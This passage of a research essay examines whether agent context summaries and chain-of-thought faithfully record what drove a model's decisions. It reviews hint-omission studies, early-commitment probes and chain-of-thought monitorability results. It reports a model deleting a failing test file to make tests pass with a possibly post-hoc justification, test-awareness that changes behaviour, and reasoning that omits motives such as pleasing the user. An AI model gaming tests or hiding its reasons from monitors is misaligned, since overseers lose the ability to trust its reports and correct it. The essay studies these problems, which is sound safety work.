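It is less clear that this confusion made the agents lose their plan. The summary's description of the hook had no clear relation to whether the agent kept the hook, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries. However, every summary contained something negative about reaching Pi's copying, so there was little variation to compare.

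Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, offer better evidence that such claims do harm. They studied agents working with simulated apps and traced each failed run back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of 35 failures, the agent had carried out a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the apps' output and another three contradicted it.

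In one task, a user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary described this only as sending the friend a list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Once the history is gone, an agent can't tell which entries in the summary came from an app and which the summariser inferred.

Min and Chen then had another model delete every entry that had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This is stronger evidence of cause than reading failed runs, because Min and Chen changed the summaries and observed the effect.

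But the method removes plans as well as mistakes, since an agent's own plan has no source in its tools' output. If the Pi summary had included the decision to use an invisible widget, the filter might have deleted it. The facts that made the plan possible would probably have survived, because the agent had read them in Pi's code, but agents with those facts didn't always draw the same conclusion.

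### One session and a home-made tool

Woolford and Suzuki chose their session because a compaction had visibly changed the agent's direction, and they found only a handful of similar, less clear cases. The standard summary led to a change of plan in 22 of 35 runs, but this doesn't mean that most summaries change an agent's plans. The plan in this session was unusually easy to lose, since it was settled but not yet saved to disk.

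The choice may also have put pi-vcc at a disadvantage, since pi-vcc was compacting the original session when the agent lost its plan. But the choice can't explain why the standard summary did equally badly.

Woolford designed both the winning method and the test, but advance registration and blind scoring make it harder to favour one's own tool. Woolford and Suzuki also published the frozen session so that others can repeat the experiment. When they had four other models score the runs, three reproduced every registered result for Qwen, while the fourth often failed to find the agent's code. A larger concern is that the case may suit TC, because the test rewards an agent for continuing as before and the agent's earlier plan was a good one. If the plan were bad, the same kind of record could make it harder to abandon.

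With GPT-6.1 Terra, the difference was even larger, 14 of 20 runs with TC against none with a standard summary. Every summary that Terra wrote presented the session as a finished investigation that hadn't found a hook. But Terra was continuing work that Qwen had begun, and Woolford and Suzuki didn't run it with the full history, so it's unknown how often Terra would have followed Qwen's plan without a compaction. The result still shows that TC's advantage over a standard summary isn't limited to one model.

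Broader studies also find that summaries change decisions, though they measure the change differently. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at many points in their work with simulated apps. At each point, they sampled 24 possible next actions based on a summary, without carrying them out, and compared these with the actions the same agent chose with its full history. On their scale, 0 means that every action was equally likely in both cases, and 1 means that the two sets of choices had no actions in common.

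The difference was 0.149 when an older summary was used and the newer work was kept word for word. It rose to 0.233 when a summary replaced the newer work too, and to 0.289 when the software left that work out. So the updated summary preserved some of the influence of recent work, but less than the original text did. A different next action doesn't always mean a different plan, since an agent may only look up two things in another order.

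In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether company reports were good, bad or neutral news for investors. Reading the same quarterly filing again changed the judgement in 7.0% of cases, while reading a summary about 4% as long as the filing changed it in 31.5% of cases. For transcripts of calls with investors, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%.

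The summaries of filings kept headline results but dropped many of the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. The experiment shows that an accurate summary can still lead to a different decision, but it doesn't test whether models would stick to a decision of their own, because they were judging someone else's document.

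### A decision the summariser never saw

The Pi experiment is also limited as evidence about notes because the agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show the summariser. Pi's *Compaction Reference* explains that model providers return only summaries of the real reasoning, and that old reasoning is often no longer in the model's context. Including it could make the summary request longer than the context it is meant to shorten.

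Neither reason applied to Qwen, which ran on the researchers' own hardware with its full reasoning recorded and available to the uncompacted agent. The summariser couldn't list the decision under "Key Decisions" because the software didn't pass it on. This is like a colleague writing the programmer's note after watching her screen, without being told what she was thinking.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that a summariser with access to everything would have lost the plan. The obvious next test is to rerun the same session with the reasoning included in the request. The summariser might then copy out the decision.

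Access to its earlier reasoning wouldn't guarantee that a model summarises it accurately, though. In Chu's experiments, gpt-oss-20b had access to its earlier reasoning when it wrote a summary and Qwen3-8B did not, yet gpt-oss-20b invented restrictions about twice as often. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that access to the reasoning made the summaries worse.

Developers can also train models to write summaries that preserve decisions. In *SuffiCE (2026)*, the agent writes a summary, then takes several more actions using its full history before the summary replaces that history. Those actions are a reference for judging whether the summary fits what the agent would have done.

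In the Pi session, the agent kept its plan every time it had all its text, but lost the plan when the software removed its written reasoning. For the third premise, this means a person's notes are more like the summary that replaces a transcript than like a chain-of-thought.

With this change, the premise has good support, but it no longer implies that a chain-of-thought is an incomplete record. The chain-of-thought was part of the fuller record, and the loss came from shortening it.

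## Chain-of-thought as a report of what drove the answer

The agent's full chain-of-thought in the Pi session passed the same-decision test. A user might also read it to find out why the agent chose the hook. The explanation test checks whether she can, and even a full chain-of-thought can fail it.

Suppose a model has to choose among four diagnoses, and the user mentions that she suspects the third. The model writes five sentences comparing the symptoms, then picks the third. A reader who treats those sentences as a report of the model's reasoning may believe that they influenced the answer, so different sentences would have led to a different diagnosis. The reader may also believe that they mention everything that influenced the answer, including the user's suspicion if that played a part, and that they show when the model decided, so all four diagnoses were still open when it began to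 write.

Each of these beliefs can be true while the others are false. The comparison of symptoms might have decided the answer after the user's suspicion, which the text omits, had already made that answer much more likely. Or the text might include the suspicion, but the model might have chosen the third diagnosis before it wrote anything about symptoms.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

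Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer by cutting the reasoning short or altering it, then having the model answer from the changed version. According to Jo's summary in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), models often gave the same answer anyway. This suggests that the text had little influence in those cases, although a model that loses part of its reasoning can sometimes work out the missing part without writing it down.

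Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to a 2025 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the written reasoning never mentioned the position. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers praised the quality of the stockings on the right.

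Those models wrote out their reasoning only because a prompt told them to. Korbak and colleagues point out that such reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as any other output. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward only the final answer, so one might expect the reasoning to be more candid.

Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *CompAct-Bench*, tested this with reasoning models. They added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and looked at cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought contained an argument for the hinted answer but no mention of the hint.

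At these rates, a reader learns little when the chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint sways the model in 500 of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those and in none of the others. The reader can be certain that the hint swayed the 125 answers that mention it. But it also swayed 375 of the 875 answers that don't, or 43%. Before reading, she would have put the chance at 50%, so not finding a mention lowers her estimate by only 7 percentage points.

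### When the model settles on an answer

Several studies from 2026 try to read a model's answer from its hidden state before the answer appears in the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues (2026) use the hidden state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning starts. They average these hidden states over questions the model will answer with yes, do the same for no, and subtract one average from the other. For a new question, they measure how closely the hidden state points in the resulting direction. They also shuffle which answer comes first, so that a preference for option A isn't mistaken for a preference for yes.

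According to Jo's summary of the results, this probe could tell the two kinds of question apart more than 90% of the time on most tasks. When Cox and colleagues pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction, the answer flipped in over half of cases, so the direction affects what the model concludes.

An early leaning isn't necessarily a decision, though. If a model tends to be right both before and after it reasons, its first leaning will predict its final answer even when the reasoning is a real check that could have overturned it. Similarly, a doctor's tests are worth doing even if her first impression matches her final diagnosis nine times out of ten.

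Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, followed the leaning token by token. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At every token before the verdict, they computed

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would give to each verdict if it had to state one now. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer was ahead by at least 2 and didn't fall behind again. A lead of 2 means that the model gives one verdict 88% and the other 12%.

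The model committed to an answer 17 to 20 tokens before its verdict became readable on the even-or-odd questions, and 31 tokens before on questions about which of two sums was larger. It also committed early to wrong answers, so the measure tracks the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. The lead was shorter but still present in a stricter repeat with cleaner response formats.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. In the basic version of the task, the verdict began about 43 tokens into the response, so the model committed after about 26. By then it may have written out the sum and had only the rest of the required format left to produce. The comparison task is better evidence of early commitment, since the model committed within the first five or six tokens on average. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the text after commitment is unfaithful. When they tried to change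 δ directly, it shifted slightly, but the final answers didn't reliably change.

Jo studied a single question. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model has to recommend walking or driving. Only driving gets the car there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Letting it reason first barely helped. (In an early version of the experiment reasoning did seem to help, but only because a limit on length had cut off many runs before they reached an answer.)

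To find out whether the recommendation was present beforehand, Jo used a second model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states. Just before the recommendation, this model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs. On unrelated text it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so it was not generally biased toward the word. It also often answered "walk" when the tokens it was given contained only "drive", so it was not simply copying the word from them.

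The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that the model had decided *before reasoning*. At the very start of the response, the second model answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation, and the rise from 6 to 10 could easily be chance. Immediately before the recommendation, it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that reasoning sometimes overrides it late. Alternatively, the second model may have been detecting how prominent walking was in the discussion, not what the first model was about to recommend. Its answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even with access to the hidden states for the answer itself, it got only 2 of 16 right when asked an open question about what the model would answer, compared with 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

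Models seem to settle on an answer earlier when the task is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a probe can predict a model's final answer from its hidden state with how well another model can predict it from the text so far. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, while the model reading the text could do so only later. On harder questions, both predictions improved together, as one would expect if the model was still working out the answer as it wrote. Wu and colleagues' interruption experiments fit this pattern, since models stopped early on mathematics problems did worse than those that had written more.

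### Hidden influences on behaviour

The hint experiments establish an influence by changing the question, but researchers can also look for influences inside the network and change those. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns hidden states into short verbal descriptions. In one test, a simulated user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The descriptions of its hidden state included the phrase "safety evaluation context", but the model did not mention a test.

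A description like this might be wrong, and even a correct one wouldn't show that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore weakened three patterns in the network associated with being tested or watched, and ran its behavioural tests again. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Weakening unrelated patterns had smaller effects or no reliable effect.

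This is good evidence that an internal sense of being tested affects behaviour, but it only partly concerns what the text leaves out. Weakening the patterns also made the model write about tests less often, so the experiment reduced stated and unstated suspicion together. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model. It also had a second method of detecting suspicion, which agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

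Another case from the same system card comes closer to showing a reason missing from the written reasoning. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file, writing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. Grading and penalties came up repeatedly in the descriptions of its hidden state at that point, but never in its written reasoning. Anthropic didn't test whether concern about a grade drove the deletion. If it did, the stated reason was a justification rather than the cause.

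Later measurements leave the same gap. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that another model made this judgement from readings of the hidden state. The figure includes cases in which the model mentioned the test, so it is not the share of decisions with a concealed cause.

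The clearest demonstration uses very small models and short answers instead of chains-of-thought. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a 0.8-billion-parameter model two documents that contradicted each other, for example on whether the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 or 1989. Even when told to describe any disagreement first, the model mentioned one only 35% of the time. Assefa and Cho could examine its hidden state as it answered and tell almost perfectly which document it was using.

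The researchers then pushed the hidden state towards one document or the other. The model had been using the second document in 51.5% of cases. Pushing one way raised this to 74.7% and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while pushes in a random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%. The model was making a choice that changed its answer, and users would usually see no sign of it. A larger model that reasons at length before it answers might well discuss the conflict, so the percentages can't be applied to such models.

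### Why a hint is easier to omit than a calculation

A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" in a single pass. It doesn't need to write "the user suggested C" to use the hint, because the hint remains in the transcript for every later pass. If the model did write that sentence in its reasoning and someone deleted it, the model could still answer C.

A long calculation is different because, within one pass, results move only upwards through the network's layers. The model can use those results when it processes later tokens, but Korbak and colleagues explain that in the usual design, a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it as text. The model therefore has to use the chain-of-thought when a calculation has more sequential steps than one pass can handle. If someone deleted an intermediate result from the text, the model would have to work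 it out again or get the answer wrong.

Korbak and colleagues call these two reasons for reasoning in text *propensity* and *necessity*. Propensity is a habit that training could weaken, such as mentioning a hint. Necessity applies when a model can't continue on a hard problem without writing down a partial result. The 25% and 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment measure only propensity, so they aren't evidence that models leave out most of the steps in a difficult proof.

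*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that *MonitorBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared added cues that mainly changed the final answer with added conditions that the model had to take into account along the way. Readers had more trouble detecting the cues. The results in *Reasoning Theater* are consistent with this, since the text kept up with the model's hidden state on hard questions but lagged behind it on easy ones.

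When a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text must contain something the model uses, but people may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, since models learn from ordinary language. The text may also leave out something relevant. An agent repairing a large program has to write down many of its steps, but its reason for preferring one repair may be as simple as the hint. A wish to please the user, for instance, takes no calculation, so the agent can act on it without writing it down. Such motives are among the easiest things to omit, though they are often what a reader most wants to know.

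Barez and colleagues conclude from such omissions that a chain-of-thought isn't an explanation. They call stated reasoning faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it discloses all the relevant causes. This standard doesn't require a line of text for every internal operation, but they describe models that still fail to meet it. One model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with separate work on the digits, but when asked how, it describes the method taught in school.

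(The addition example concerns an account the model gave afterwards, so it is weaker evidence about chain-of-thought.)

Korbak and colleagues accept that the chain-of-thought is incomplete and still recommend reading it. Their position is closer to that of Barez and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both. The papers differ mostly in the reader they have in mind. Barez and colleagues worry about people who trust an answer because the reasoning looks good. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. A doctor who relies on plausible reasoning can do harm if the answer actually came from a hint in the patient's file.

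Korbak and colleagues have in mind someone who reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A line such as "Let's hack" is useful to that reader even if half of all misbehaviour leaves no such line, provided the reader doesn't treat the absence of one as proof of good behaviour. Both groups can be right, because the evidence is much stronger for using the text to raise suspicion than for using it to remove suspicion.

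### How much a reader can predict

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) measures how well such a reader does. One model performs a task, and another, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. Some of the 13 evaluations add a hint and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify which way the model used. In the rest, the question is about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

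The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain-of-thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not clearly make models harder to monitor in the two training runs OpenAI examined. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one in ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation.

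Results varied by subject, and monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model was tailoring its judgement to please the user. This fits the idea that simple motives leave little trace. OpenAI could improve the scores by asking the model a follow-up question, for example whether it had used the hint. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before it replied to that question, and less from the reply. Asking afterwards seems a promising way to predict what happened, though the model writes the extra text after the decision.

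Results from newer models make some of these findings look dated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability on the same set of tests, with a few additions. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, and on almost all the tasks at medium effort.

The main cause was that Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often very short or empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tasks but not in two others. One of those two adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning contained what looked like independent grounds for each answer.

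That result is harder to judge than a plain omission. If an opinion raises the share of runs giving an answer from 30% to 50%, some of those runs would have given that answer anyway, and their stated reasons may be the real ones. Nobody can tell from a single text whether it came from one of these runs. The word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent study raised the same difficulty.

On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol. An influence can therefore appear in the answer but not in the reasoning, and a reader looking for what mattered should check both. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

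OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task that can be done this way has grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity. A single pass is still limited, but more tasks now fall within that limit, and for those the reader again depends on the model's habit of writing down its reasoning.

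Other developers report a milder change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's statement that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", though its reasoning remains "legible" and "informative". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The companies used their own private tests, so these statements can't be used to rank their models, but none of the three reports an improvement.

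### Readers who see only a summary

Most people can't apply the explanation test to the full text of a model's reasoning, because they never see it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models give outsiders only summaries, by design. Google's Vertex AI shows the full reasoning in its console, but programs that call the model get only a signed code instead. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in 2025, the three whose full reasoning it used were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

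A chain-of-thought can leave out part of what drove the answer, and a summary of it can leave out more. If a model mentions a hint in 39% of the cases where it used one, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, the reader learns of the hint in 27% of those cases. A reader who finds no mention can't tell whether the model never wrote one or the summary dropped it. Summaries can also distort what they keep. In *CompAct-Bench*, for example, agents received summaries that presented guesses as conclusions.

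*The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a study by Algaba and colleagues (2026) in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much summaries or full reasoning helped varied substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the original question.

Even professional evaluators have only partial access to models' reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead on how often each mentioned being tested.

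Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning, along with enough detail about the model's design to check whether it still needs to reason in text. Without the raw text, nobody outside a company can reproduce its monitorability scores. Companies have reasons to withhold the text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues add that showing it to all users might pressure developers to train the reasoning to look acceptable, which would make it less useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer.
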